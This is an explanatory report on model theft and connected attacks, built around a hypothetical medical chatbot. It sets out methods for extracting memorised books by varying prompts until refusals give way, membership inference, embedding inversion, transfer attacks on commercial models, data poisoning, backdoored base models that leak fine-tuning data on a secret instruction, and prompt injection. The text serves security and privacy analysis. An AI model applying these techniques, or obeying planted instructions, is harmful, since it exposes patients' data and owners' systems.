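Training-data extraction makes a generative model reproduce text from its training data. It works because models memorise some of that data, meaning their weights store enough information to regenerate particular passages. System-prompt extraction targets the developer's standing instructions, usually by getting the model to repeat them. These instructions are in the model's input rather than its weights, so the attacker recovers text the model has just received.

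### How much text a model can repeat

The usual test of memorisation is to give a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. This works well for comparing models, but it doesn't show whether someone could recover a long document.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short passage from the beginning of a book and asked it to continue. If the continuation was close enough to the real text, they kept asking for more until the model refused, the text reached an ending or the query budget ran out. Two of the models refused the initial request, so the researchers varied it until one version succeeded, a known method of getting round refusals. They measured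 how much of the book appeared in the output, counting only long stretches of nearly identical text.

For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best run on each model gave these results:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Attempts needed to get round refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

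These figures come from an extreme case, because the researchers mostly chose books that an earlier study found an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had heavily memorised. They also used different settings for each commercial model, so the table isn't a fair ranking. Most experiments on the eleven copyrighted books recovered no more than 10%, but the researchers recovered nearly all of two copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They told the four companies about the attack in September 2025, and in December it still worked on some of the systems.

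A famous novel is also a poor stand-in for a patient's notes, because copies and quotations of it appear all over the internet. A model may have seen the same sentences many times, while a consultation note might appear in the training data once. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), guidance from the French data protection regulator, lists duplicated data as a warning sign of memorisation, but it also lists rare data and fine-tuning on personal data, and the medical company has both. A patient with an unusual disease may therefore be more exposed than the hundreds of patients with a cough.

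### How well membership inference works

The strongest membership attacks rely on reference models. The attacker trains many models similar to the target, some with a given record and some without it, then compares the target's error on that record with the errors of both groups. Training even one large language model is expensive, so most researchers either used weaker attacks or tested strong ones on small models.

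In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They reported the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that an attack gives a random training record a higher score than a random one from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

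When each model made one pass through a training set of the usual size for it, the AUC was highest, at 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters and only 0.553 for the largest. Repetition clearly raised the AUC, which went from 0.620 to 0.744 for a 44-million-parameter model when the researchers halved the data and trained on each example twice.

Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8 with attacks that needed much less computation. These studies often treated text from before a model's training cutoff as training data and later text as outside data. An attack could therefore score well by recognising newer text, without detecting whether a text was in the training data. In controlled tests, such attacks often did barely better than guessing.

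Membership inference currently looks like a limited threat to data that a large model sees once among billions of other passages. Fine-tuning is probably more dangerous because developers often train several times on a much smaller dataset, but Hayes and colleagues tested only models trained from scratch. CNIL's *Ensuring the security of an AI system’s development* notes that exploiting a software flaw to reach the training data can be easier than inferring membership.

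Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between a record's vulnerability to membership inference and how easily they could extract it. A company that tests for one of these attacks therefore learns little about the other.

### What a stolen model gives away

A thief who has the model's weights can search for memorised text without facing the chatbot's filters and rate limits. They can also see the probability of every possible next token, which may reveal that a name was the second most likely continuation even when it never appears in an answer.

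Experiments on open models are a reasonable guide to what such a thief could do, because anyone can download their weights. Ahmed and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Cooper and others recovered entire memorised books, nearly word for word, from Llama 3.1 70B after giving it a short opening passage. Direct access to the weights also allows some attacks that don't involve prompting the model for text. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that used the parameters of small neural-network classifiers to reconstruct examples from their training data. Nobody has shown that this works for the whole training set of a large language model, which usually contains far more data than the weights could store.

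Stealing the weights doesn't expose the service's library of drug leaflets, its system prompt or patients' questions, which are stored elsewhere. If the company later trained the model on any of these, though, the weights may reveal some of that data.

A student model trained on harvested answers discloses much less. It was not trained on the consultation notes, so it can contain a patient's details only if they appeared in the answers or its base model had already learned them from another source. The student is also a poor target for membership inference, because its errors reflect its own training. A close functional copy would be more useful, since it reproduces the confidence values that reveal membership. Jagielski and colleagues had this kind of copy in mind when they distinguished reconnaissance from theft.

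An attacker can practise on even an imperfect substitute model to find out which kinds of question draw out memorised text. If they have also learned the target model's architecture, they can build reference models that behave more like it.

### How stolen data helps to copy a model

A competitor who stole the consultation notes could fine-tune the same free base model and get something close to the medical company's product without stealing its weights or querying its chatbot. For a company like this, the training data may be more valuable to a thief than the model.

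Someone who has stolen a model's weights can often try to extract the system prompt from the public chatbot. If they succeed, they have most of the product. The prompt is also confidential data if it contains a clinic's name or details of an unpublished contract. It is therefore defensible to count prompt extraction as model extraction, as Zhao and colleagues do, or to list it separately, as Vassilev and colleagues do.

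An extracted prompt may be wrong, since the model can generate plausible instructions that aren't in the real prompt. To check, an attacker can extract the prompt in several ways and compare the results. But a rough version may be enough if the attacker only wants to copy the product's behaviour.

Owners can also use membership inference to investigate suspected thieves. If a rival's model has unusually low error on answers that the medical company's chatbot wrote, the rival may have trained on them. As with other tests for copying, training on similar text could produce the same result, so the owner would need to compare the model's error on those answers with its error on similar answers that the rival certainly never saw.

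### Turning stored vectors back into text

Retrieval systems also store the data as lists of numbers. To find relevant leaflets, the medical chatbot uses an embedding model to turn each passage into one of these lists, called an embedding or vector. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors, so the system can quickly compare a patient's question with thousands of stored passages. The vectors look meaningless to a person, so a company may protect them less carefully than the original text.

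Embedding inversion recovers the original text from a stolen embedding vector. The attacker guesses the text, runs the guess through the same embedding model and compares the result with the stolen vector. A second model, trained for the purpose, uses the difference to correct the guess, and the attacker repeats the process. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages, which are about a sentence or two long. Longer passages were harder to recover exactly. The team also recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes.

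This attack needs access to the embedding model, which is easy to get if the model is free to download or available through an API. If the company uses a private model, stealing it or building a good substitute could make a stolen database readable. Drug leaflets are public, so inverting their vectors does little harm. If the company also stores vectors of patients' earlier conversations, it should protect those vectors as carefully as the conversations.

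### When a stolen model is a personal-data breach

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data as a personal-data breach when it results from a security failure. Theft of the consultation notes themselves fairly clearly meets this definition, but whether theft of the weights alone does depends on whether they contain personal data.

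According to *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025), the Hamburg and Danish authorities initially held that large language models don't contain personal data, because training turns the data into abstract mathematical representations and probability weights. On that view, copying the weights would not in itself disclose anyone's data. The paper argues, however, that memorised data can make the model itself personal data. The extraction experiments support this argument, because encoding a record as numbers offers little protection if someone can recover it by prompting the model.

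The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, wrote in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that regulators must judge separately whether each model is anonymous. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, deliberately or not. The test covers all means that the owner or another person is reasonably likely to use.

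The opinion is also directly relevant to theft because it tells regulators to consider people who were never meant to have access, the possible disclosure of the model itself, and what someone could do with direct access. Measures that only change a model's outputs may give no protection against someone with direct access. The medical company therefore can't call its model anonymous simply because the chatbot refuses to discuss individual patients.

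If a model is not anonymous, it contains personal data that someone could realistically extract, and an unauthorised copy gives the thief access to that data. It shouldn't matter whether the thief has looked for the data yet, just as it doesn't matter whether someone who steals an unencrypted laptop has opened the files. This seems the most natural reading of the EDPB's opinion, but it is an inference, because none of the four questions put to the EDPB was about breaches.

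CNIL went further in January 2026, though its guidance deals with the extraction of personal data rather than the theft of a model. If someone extracts personal data from a model, the provider must consider whether a breach has occurred. If the breach is likely to put people at risk, the provider must notify the regulator within 72 hours, and if the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. The provider is not necessarily at fault for a breach, for example if it had tested the model properly and an unforeseeable new technique defeated its precautions. In serious cases CNIL can require a provider to retrain or remove the model, although this does not affect copies that have already been stolen.

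CNIL also allows for a middle case, in which a model contains personal data but the system around it is protected well enough to make extraction very unlikely. Use of that system may fall outside the GDPR. One condition is that users have no realistic way to access or recover the model itself. Theft of the weights removes this protection, so a company that relied on it might lose its exemption.

The law has since moved towards judging anonymity from the data holder's position. The EU's Court of Justice considered this in *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, published for consultation in July 2026, follow the same approach. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another.

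That could help the owner of a stolen model if the thief has no realistic way of identifying anyone. The law firm VISCHER (2024) had already argued from a similar principle that it doesn't matter what analysing the weights might reveal, because a normal user reaches the model through prompts. But analysing the weights is one of the main things a thief can do that a customer can't.

Mondaq's *The EDPB’s Anonymisation Standard* describes two methods in the EDPB's draft guidelines for assessing whether data is anonymous. The contextual method examines what each relevant party could realistically do, and can go wrong if the assessor doesn't know a party's capabilities. The simplified method is more cautious and leaves those capabilities out, so it seems much safer after a model theft, when the owner usually doesn't know who the thief is. According to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous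 Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain*, data counts as anonymous under the draft if nobody can isolate an individual's record, link it to another dataset or draw a specific and meaningful inference from it. A memorised note about a patient with a rare disease could fail all three criteria.

Seventy-two hours is too little time to start testing a model for memorisation, so a company that has fine-tuned a model on medical notes should run those tests before release. If it can't show that extracting personal data from the model is very unlikely, it should plan to treat a theft of the weights as a breach. In a distillation campaign, the rival receives only the model's answers, so personal data is disclosed only if some of those answers contained it.

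Model theft also raises a copyright question for the publishers and authors whose work is in the training data. Ahmed and colleagues report that a German court, in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, found that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy. The ruling was under appeal when they wrote. If it stands, someone who copies a model's weights may also be copying the works the model memorised.

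### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy limits how much a training method's result can depend on any one record. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let *M* be the training method, which includes some randomness. The method is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[ *M*(*D*) ∈ *S* ] ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> Pr[ *M*(*D*′) ∈ *S* ] + *δ*

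A small *ε* means adding or removing one patient's note barely changes which models training is likely to produce. *δ* is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. In the most common method for neural networks, the developer caps each example's influence on each training step and adds random noise.

The definition puts a ceiling on membership inference. When *δ* is zero, no attack can have an advantage above

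(*e*<sup>*ε*</sup> − 1) / (*e*<sup>*ε*</sup> + 1)

The formula gives 0.05 for *ε* = 0.1, 0.46 for *ε* = 1 and 0.99 for *ε* = 5. The last value leaves almost no guarantee, but developers often choose a large *ε* because a smaller one requires more noise, which reduces accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues cite the 2020 US census, which used 19.61. The formula describes the worst case, and real attacks may be much less successful, so Vassilev and colleagues also recommend testing the model, for instance by planting artificial records in the training data and checking whether the model reveals them.

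The guarantee also applies to each record, not to each person the law protects, who may have contributed many records. If one patient contributed 20 notes and *ε* is 0.1 for each note, *ε* for the patient is 2, and the ceiling rises from 0.05 to 0.76. Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about the whole dataset, and several studies found that it failed to prevent property inference. It also doesn't protect system prompts or retrieved documents, because they aren't training data.

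Differential privacy also does not prevent anyone from copying the model. If the medical company had trained its fever tool with differential privacy, the noise might have changed the weight for fever from 1.2 to 1.1, but an attacker could still find the new value with three queries, and a contractor could copy the weight file just as easily.

Differential privacy is unusually useful after a theft because its guarantee holds whatever anyone later does with the trained model, so it also covers the stolen copy. Output filters and rate limits protect only the copy that the company still controls. Machine unlearning, which removes a person's data from a trained model at their request, has the same limit. The company can apply it to its own model, but the thief's copy will still contain whatever it had memorised.

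## How theft connects with manipulation and insecure supply chains

The contractor who copied the medical company's weight file had a password to the storage server. If that password also let him save files there, he could have replaced the model with one that gives worse advice. Copying a model requires only the ability to read it, while manipulation requires changing the model, its training data or its inputs. The two often go together because a thief can use a copy to plan a manipulation, and some manipulations make a model output secret information.

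### Ways of changing what a model does

An evasion attack changes an input to a finished model, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets the answer wrong. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples, and in model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's weights. NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025) associates model poisoning mainly with federated learning, where many participants send updates to a shared model, and with suppliers who tamper with a model before handing it over. Prompt injection hides an instruction in text that the model reads, such as the doctored web page that made the medical chatbot recommend a supplement.

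The company's fever tool is simple enough to show how evasion works. It adds 1.2 for each degree of fever above 37 °C and 0.5 for each day of illness, subtracts 2, and advises seeing a doctor if the total is above zero. A patient with one degree of fever and two days of illness scores 0.2, so the tool advises a visit. An insurer that doesn't want to pay for the visit could lower both inputs by 0.12, to 0.88 degrees and 1.88 days, which brings the total just below zero and changes the advice to "stay at home".

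For any model that adds up weighted features in this way, an attacker who shifts every feature by *ε* in the most damaging direction changes the total by

Δ*z* = *ε* (|*w*<sub>1</sub>| + |*w*<sub>2</sub>| + … + |*w*<sub>*d*</sub>|)

With two features, the insurer needed a shift large enough that someone might notice it. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the average weight were 0.1, a shift of 0.01 in each value would change the total by about 3. Neural networks are more complicated, but small shifts add up in them too, so tiny changes across a whole picture can lead to a wrong answer.

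### Read access and write access

An intruder who breaks into a company's model storage can gain the access needed both to steal models and to alter them. The Coalition for Secure AI, an open project that writes security guidance for AI, gives an example in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025). A malicious insider exploits misconfigured storage permissions to alter a model's weights, which affects every application built on that model. The same permissions would presumably let the insider copy the weights.

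Theft mainly harms the owner, at least at first, but if the intruder alters the model, patients may get dangerous advice. The company can fix an altered model by restoring a clean copy, though it also has to find out who received bad advice in the meantime. It can't undo a theft this way, because the thief's copy still works.

Defences against theft can be useless against tampering, and vice versa. A cap on outgoing data would delay the theft of a 140-gigabyte file by days, but it wouldn't stop an intruder from changing a few thousand weights, which only requires sending in a few kilobytes. A company can detect tampering by comparing the file's checksum, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, with a stored one. Copying the file doesn't change its checksum, so a match rules out tampering but not theft.

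The company can at least separate read access from write access. The machines that answer patients need to read the weights, but they don't need to overwrite the master copy. Someone who broke into one of them could then steal the model but not change what other machines load. The company could set similar limits for most employees who work on the training data.

Read access can help an attacker whose aim is manipulation. NIST notes that attackers who can't modify the data, code or weights may still need to see them to carry out the strongest white-box attacks.

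### Practising on a substitute

Many evasion attacks rely on the model's gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each part of the input. An attacker with only a customer's account can't calculate it. Papernot, Jha and colleagues instead trained a substitute model on the victim model's outputs and calculated the substitute's gradient (*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, 2016).

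Researchers uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online service, which used them to train a classifier that was 94.97% accurate. The researchers couldn't inspect the classifier and saw only the digit it chose for each image. To build a substitute, they had the service label 150 other images of digits and trained a network on them. They then made a copy of each image, altered slightly in a way that affected the substitute's answer, had the service label the copies, and trained the substitute again on the larger set. They did this for six rounds, doubling the set each time. In a second version, they started with 100 digits they had drawn themselves on a laptop's trackpad and ended up with 6,400 images.

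The substitutes were mediocre classifiers. The first classified 81.20% of test digits correctly, and the one that began with the trackpad drawings only 67.00%. But when the researchers altered 10,000 images to fool these substitutes, the MetaMind model misclassified up to 84.24% of the images made with the first and 78.72% of those made with the second. They repeated the attack on models hosted by Amazon and Google, using logistic regressions as substitutes, and those models misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered inputs, respectively.

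A substitute's accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness. In a test on traffic signs, adversarial examples made with the least accurate of three substitutes fooled the victim about as often as those made with the other two, or more often. The attacker needs a substitute whose answers change at roughly the same points as the victim's, which is closer to fidelity, as Jagielski and colleagues later defined it, than to accuracy.

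A rough copy can be enough because the attacker can allow a margin for error. When the fever tool rounded its probabilities, the attacker recovered weights of 1.19 and 0.48 and a constant of −1.99, all slightly wrong. On this copy, the insurer's patient scores 0.16, and lowering both features by 0.10 seems to be enough to change the advice. On the real tool, that shift leaves a score of 0.03, and the advice is still to see a doctor. Lowering both features by 0.15 changes the advice on both the copy and the real tool.

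These results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers had created the victim models in their own accounts, and the tasks were easy by later standards. To reach 84.24%, they also let each pixel change by up to 30% of the range from black to white. A person could still read the digit, but would probably notice that the image had been altered.

### Why attacks carry over between models

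An attack transfers when it is designed for one model and also works on another. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks that change a model's input can transfer, while those that change its internal numbers usually can't.

Their proof uses two networks that give the same output for every input. Write the first as *f*(*x*) = *w* · *φ*(*x*), where *φ*(*x*) is a list of *H* internal numbers and *w* contains the weights that turn them into an output. The second network rotates the internal numbers and adjusts its weights to compensate. An altered input has exactly the same effect on both, since the two networks agree on every input. But suppose an attacker adds a change *δ* directly to the internal numbers. The first network's output moves by *w* · *δ*, and the second's moves by *w* · (*Q* *δ*), where *Q* is the rotation. If the rotation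 is random and the attacker has chosen the best *δ* for the first network, the average size of the effect on the second is only about

√(2 / (*π* *H*))

of the effect on the first. For *H* = 4,096 that is 1.2%, and half the time the change pushes the output the wrong way.

Gupta and colleagues then trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture and data but different random starting points. Images altered to attack one classifier worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. Changes to the internal layers transferred much less often. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much there.

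This suggests a practical difference between stolen weights and a substitute. Someone who wants to fool the medical chatbot through its ordinary interface can practise on a model that behaves like it. An intruder who plans to break in briefly and alter a few weights needs a copy of the real ones, because they couldn't use even a perfect imitation to work out which weights to change. This is an inference, since Gupta and colleagues altered what the networks computed, not their weights, but the same reasoning should apply.

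### Transfer to current models

Recent attacks on commercial models often don't copy the victim model first. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used four publicly available image encoders, models that turn pictures into vectors, as substitutes for the victim. They altered one picture until the encoders gave it a vector close to that of a different target picture. No pixel value could change by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They then showed the altered picture to commercial models and checked whether the models described the target.

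For three of the models they tested, the results were:

| Model | Description judged to match the target | All target keywords present | Judged to match, with two more substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 20% | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 16% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 48% | 99% |

The main test used only 100 pairs of pictures, and the judge was a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, that was also one of the models attacked. The stricter keyword measure gives a much weaker result, because a description can pass the judge while missing some details. The attack was also weak on the two GPT-6 models when the researchers limited each change to 4 steps out of 255, which would be harder for a person to see.

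An attack built on a good substitute may still fail to transfer. A 2023 method that relied on one encoder at a time succeeded at most 3% of the time on the same three models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also reports that direct transfer works less well against closed commercial models, because they differ more from the available substitutes.

Attackers can also fit an attack too closely to the substitute model, which makes it less likely to work on the target. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that alter both a picture and its caption. A common procedure altered the caption, then the picture, then the caption again. They found that the third step tended to fit the attack to the substitute's peculiarities. Dropping that step and choosing more carefully which words to change improved transfer between research models by 8 to 15 percentage points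 on one dataset, and took about a third of the time.

Whether an attack carries over to another model also depends on the attacker's goal. Gupta and colleagues cite two groups who found that images designed to get round one model's refusals seemingly didn't work on others. They suggest that a picture acts on such models less like an input and more like a change to their internal numbers, so an attack carries over only if the two models represent pictures in similar ways. The high success rates that Zhao and colleagues achieved would fit this explanation if the commercial models' image encoders resemble the public ones, but outsiders can't check that.

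Theft therefore isn't necessary for this kind of attack, though it would probably help. With the actual weights, an attacker could develop the attack directly on the victim model instead of hoping that it would transfer, and might succeed with smaller changes. The medical company has already given attackers much of this advantage, because they can practise on its free base model without sending the company any queries.

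### Poisoned data that makes a model leak

Manipulating a training set can also expose the data in it. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) tested whether an attacker who adds a few examples to a training set can learn more about the examples other people contributed. The attacker poisons the data once and can then only query the finished model.

To learn whether a record was in the original training data, an attacker who can add data needs the model's answer to depend as heavily as possible on the original record. Adding many copies of the record backfires, because the model then memorises it whether or not it was in the original data, and the attacker cannot tell the two cases apart.

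A simple program might diagnose a patient by finding the three most similar patients in its training data and taking a majority vote. An attacker who wants to know whether a neighbour's record, with the diagnosis of a rare disease, is in that data can add three records: an exact copy with the right diagnosis, an exact copy with a wrong one, and a nearly identical record with the same wrong diagnosis. The attacker then queries the program once with the neighbour's details. If the neighbour's record is in the data, the three closest matches are that record and the two exact copies, so the right diagnosis wins by two votes to one. If it isn't, the nearly identical record takes the third place and the wrong diagnosis wins.

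Neural networks have no tie-breakers this clean, but the researchers found that mislabelled copies had a similar effect. On a standard set of small photographs, eight poisoned images raised the share of correctly identified training images from 7% to 59%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The eight images, about 0.02% of the data, help expose only one target, so an attacker interested in a thousand patients would need far more.

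Tramèr and colleagues also hid a six-digit number in the training text of a language model and counted how many guesses an attacker needed to find it. Adding 64 poisoned sentences reduced the median from 9,018 guesses, out of a million possibilities, to 230. They did not require the poisoned examples to look innocent, so a careful owner might have removed some. But many of the medical company's notes come from partner clinics, and its staff can't easily tell a false note from a real one about an unusual patient.

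### A base model that remembers its user's data

The supplier of a base model has a better opportunity to steal data than someone who can only add data. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that a supplier can prepare a model to reveal data that its next owner uses for fine-tuning. Before release, the supplier trains the model to respond to a special instruction by repeating questions from its training data. Another company then fine-tunes the model on private data and offers it to the public. The supplier opens an ordinary account, sends the instruction and receives questions from the private data.

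The team tested this on four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. They recovered up to 76.3% of the questions word for word under realistic conditions, and up to 94.9% when they already knew the questions' opening words.

Ordinary testing would probably not have revealed the tampering. A tampered model with 32 billion parameters scored 79.9% on a standard knowledge test, against 79.6% for the normal version. The team also tried looking for models that were suspiciously good at repeating their training questions, fine-tuning for longer to try to erase the backdoor, and training with differential privacy. None of these defences worked without making the model substantially worse.

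The attack relies largely on questions that the model memorised during fine-tuning. Models memorise them because many fine-tuning programs, some by default, train the model to predict the user's question as well as the answer. A company could train only on the answers, which should remove much of what the attack relies on, although memorised answers could still leak.

Zhang and colleagues contrast their attack with distillation. Good questions can be worth more to a competitor than a model's answers, because another strong model can answer them. If the medical company had downloaded its base model from such a supplier, the supplier could recover the questions the company had prepared from its consultation notes, have another model answer them, and train a rival chatbot. Through that one download, the supplier would have manipulated a model, disclosed patients' data and copied much of a competitor's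 product.

Two earlier studies, both called *Privacy Backdoors*, found related risks. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) tampered with base models so that membership inference worked much better on the data their users added. Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered the weights so that they could reconstruct individual fine-tuning examples. Zhang and colleagues object that, for text, this second attack needs a kind of access to the model's first layer that customers don't have.

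By tampering with the base model, Feng and Tramèr also came close to the worst-case leakage that differential privacy allows for a given *ε*. A company that doesn't trust the supplier of its base model therefore shouldn't choose a large *ε* in the hope that real attacks will be weaker than that.

### Routes through the supply chain

The Coalition for Secure AI divides the AI supply chain into data, models, applications and infrastructure. An attacker can reach the medical company through any of them, often without breaking into the company's own computers.

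An attacker can poison training data by planting false material on web pages that a developer will later collect. An attacker can also change a model without altering any documents, by changing how much of each kind of text goes into training. If a developer had chosen 80% from trusted sources, 15% from news and 5% from forums, someone who raised the forums' share to 50% would change what the model learned, but every file would still match its checksum. The coalition therefore recommends protecting the record of these proportions too.

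An attacker can tamper with a pretrained model before it reaches its user. Different teams usually handle training, fine-tuning and deployment, and an attacker can alter the model while it is stored between stages. An attacker can also fine-tune a popular model on poisoned data and offer the result for download. Smith and Ingram cite research in which the harmful behaviour appeared only after the user compressed the model to run it with less computing power, so tests on the original file would have missed it.

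A compromised software package is another route, because it can alter training data that passes through it. Hosting also adds risks. For example, if several customers share a database of embeddings, a fault in it can expose one customer's documents to another.

Smith and Ingram describe several real incidents and flaws. In most of them the attacker could change one thing in order to take another:

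| Case | What the attacker changed or could change | What the attacker took or could take |
|---|---|---|
| False "torchtriton" package, late 2022 | The package that some developers installed | User names, environment variables and personal files |
| Malicious models on Hugging Face, 2024 and 2025 | Model files, so that loading them ran hidden code | Depends on the hidden code |
| Flaws in TensorFlow's build system | Official releases of the software | Access tokens |
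| Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, reported in 2025 | A document the assistant consulted | Data the assistant could reach |

The first two were actual attacks. PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, relied on a package called torchtriton, which it kept in its own repository. Somebody uploaded a false package with the same name to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. The installer gave PyPI priority, so the attacker didn't have to alter the genuine package. The false one sent out files from users' home directories along with environment variables, settings in which developers often keep passwords. Smith and Ingram don't report any theft of weights, but a stolen password could have been a first step towards one.

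The malicious models on Hugging Face exploited Pickle, a file format that can run code as soon as someone opens the file. Researchers found more than 100 such models in early 2024. The site has since added protections, but people were still finding such models in early 2025. The weights in such a file could work normally, so testing the model's answers would not reveal the malicious code. Keras, a machine-learning toolkit, introduced a safe mode to address a similar weakness, but an attacker can bypass it by using an older file format, which Keras still loads without that protection.

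The last two entries in the table are flaws with no reported attacks. The Copilot flaw shows how prompt injection can lead to disclosure, since an attacker only has to get a document to an assistant that can read confidential files. To detect this kind of manipulation, the coalition suggests recording which functions a system normally calls and raising an alarm if a model suddenly tries to open a file or a network connection. This wouldn't detect a chatbot that only gave bad advice.

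### Copied models as components

A stolen model can become part of someone else's supply chain. After the "miqu" leak, for example, people could download the model and build on it, but at first they couldn't know who had made it, whether the uploader had changed it or what licence applied. Anyone who fine-tuned it, compressed it or merged it with another model could then upload the result under a new name.

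Suppose the contractor adds a backdoor to the medical company's model and releases it as a free "health assistant", which a small clinic downloads. The clinic now has an unlicensed model with a backdoor, and the model's weights may contain traces of other people's consultation notes. The company can't send the clinic a correction because it doesn't know the clinic has a copy.

A distilled model's origins are harder to trace, because no file passes from the teacher's owner to the student's developer. The student may come from a well-known company with a proper licence, and the company may even have had permission to use every answer it collected from the teacher. A user who wants to avoid models built on disputed data has to rely on the developer's account of how it trained them.

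### What signatures and provenance records prove

A digital signature lets users check that a file is the one its supplier released. The supplier first calculates *H*(*m*), a checksum of the model file *m*, and then uses a secret key *k* to produce a signature

*s* = Sign<sub>*k*</sub>(*H*(*m*))

Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature *s* against the file they received. If even one weight has changed, the checksum will differ and the check will fail. A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file.

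Requiring a signature from PyTorch's developers would have stopped the fake torchtriton package, because whoever uploaded it didn't have the developers' key. It would not have helped against the base models that Zhang and colleagues prepared, since in that attack the supplier tampers with the model and would sign the result. A signature also doesn't show that the signer made the model or had a right to it, so the contractor could use his own key to put a valid signature on the stolen weights.

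Provenance records are meant to supply a model's missing history. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that developers keep a manifest listing each data source, its version, origin and checksum, and how they processed it before training. They should also record any earlier models they used, including for distillation, and sign the saved versions of the model at each stage. An auditor could then trace a model from its data to its release and find the stage where somebody swapped a file.

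Such records can also help the victim of a theft. If the medical company has a signed and independently dated record of its weights, it can show that it held that exact file before the clinic downloaded it. The contractor could defeat a checksum comparison by changing one weight, but the company could still compare the two sets of weights directly.

Signatures and provenance records cannot rule out that a model was distilled from another. A manifest lists what the developer chose to include. The competitor that harvested the medical chatbot's answers could list them as "200,000 medical questions and answers, prepared in-house", with a correct checksum and a valid signature. Every check would pass, because the checks verify that the file hasn't changed since the competitor signed it, not who wrote the answers.

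Repeating the training wouldn't settle the question either. An auditor could train the model again from the listed data with the same random settings, but for a large model this would be extremely expensive, and small rounding differences between machines would make it difficult to get exactly the same weights. An exact match would prove only that the weights came from that data, not whether other models wrote some of it. Even an honest developer may not know that, since text collected from the web now includes a great deal that other models wrote.

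A signed manifest still has some value in a dispute over distillation. If the teacher model's owner can match its account records to the student model's training data, it can show that a developer who listed the answers as prepared in-house signed a false statement.

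## How NIST and MITRE ATLAS classify model theft

Threat taxonomies sort attacks into named categories, using criteria their makers choose. Two of the best-known taxonomies for AI come from NIST and MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government. NIST has one entry for model theft, which covers copying a model through queries but not copying its weight file. MITRE's taxonomy, ATLAS, covers both kinds of theft but spreads each over several entries, because its entries describe what an attacker does at each step. Both taxonomies grew out of earlier lists, the oldest of which had no category for model theft.

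### Taxonomies without model theft

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, sorted attacks on machine learning along three axes:

- **Influence:** a causative attack alters the training, while an exploratory attack leaves it alone and probes the system for information.
- **Specificity:** a targeted attack concerns one input or a few, while an indiscriminate attack concerns any input of a general kind.
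- **Security violation:** an integrity attack gets something harmful past the system, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless.

With two options on each axis, there are eight kinds of attack, and none of them is a loss of confidentiality. This is because the paper's main example is a system that labels network traffic as normal or as an intrusion, which an attacker wants to evade rather than copy.

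The paper describes something close to query-based extraction. If a system reveals when it has refused a request, an attacker can send probes to map which inputs it accepts. This could take an enormous number of probes, but an attacker who knows the learning algorithm might need only "a few well-chosen probes". The medical company's fever tool, for example, takes only three. Barreno and colleagues, though, saw this knowledge as a way to find an intrusion that would get through, and did not treat the copy as valuable in itself.

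Three of the same researchers helped revise the scheme five years later. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) added privacy as a third kind of security violation and acknowledged that the 2006 version had not captured it. They defined a privacy violation as obtaining information from the system that compromises the secrecy or privacy of its users. This clearly covers a stranger who confirms that a neighbour's record was in the training data, but it doesn't obviously cover a competitor who copies the chatbot, because the victim is then the company.

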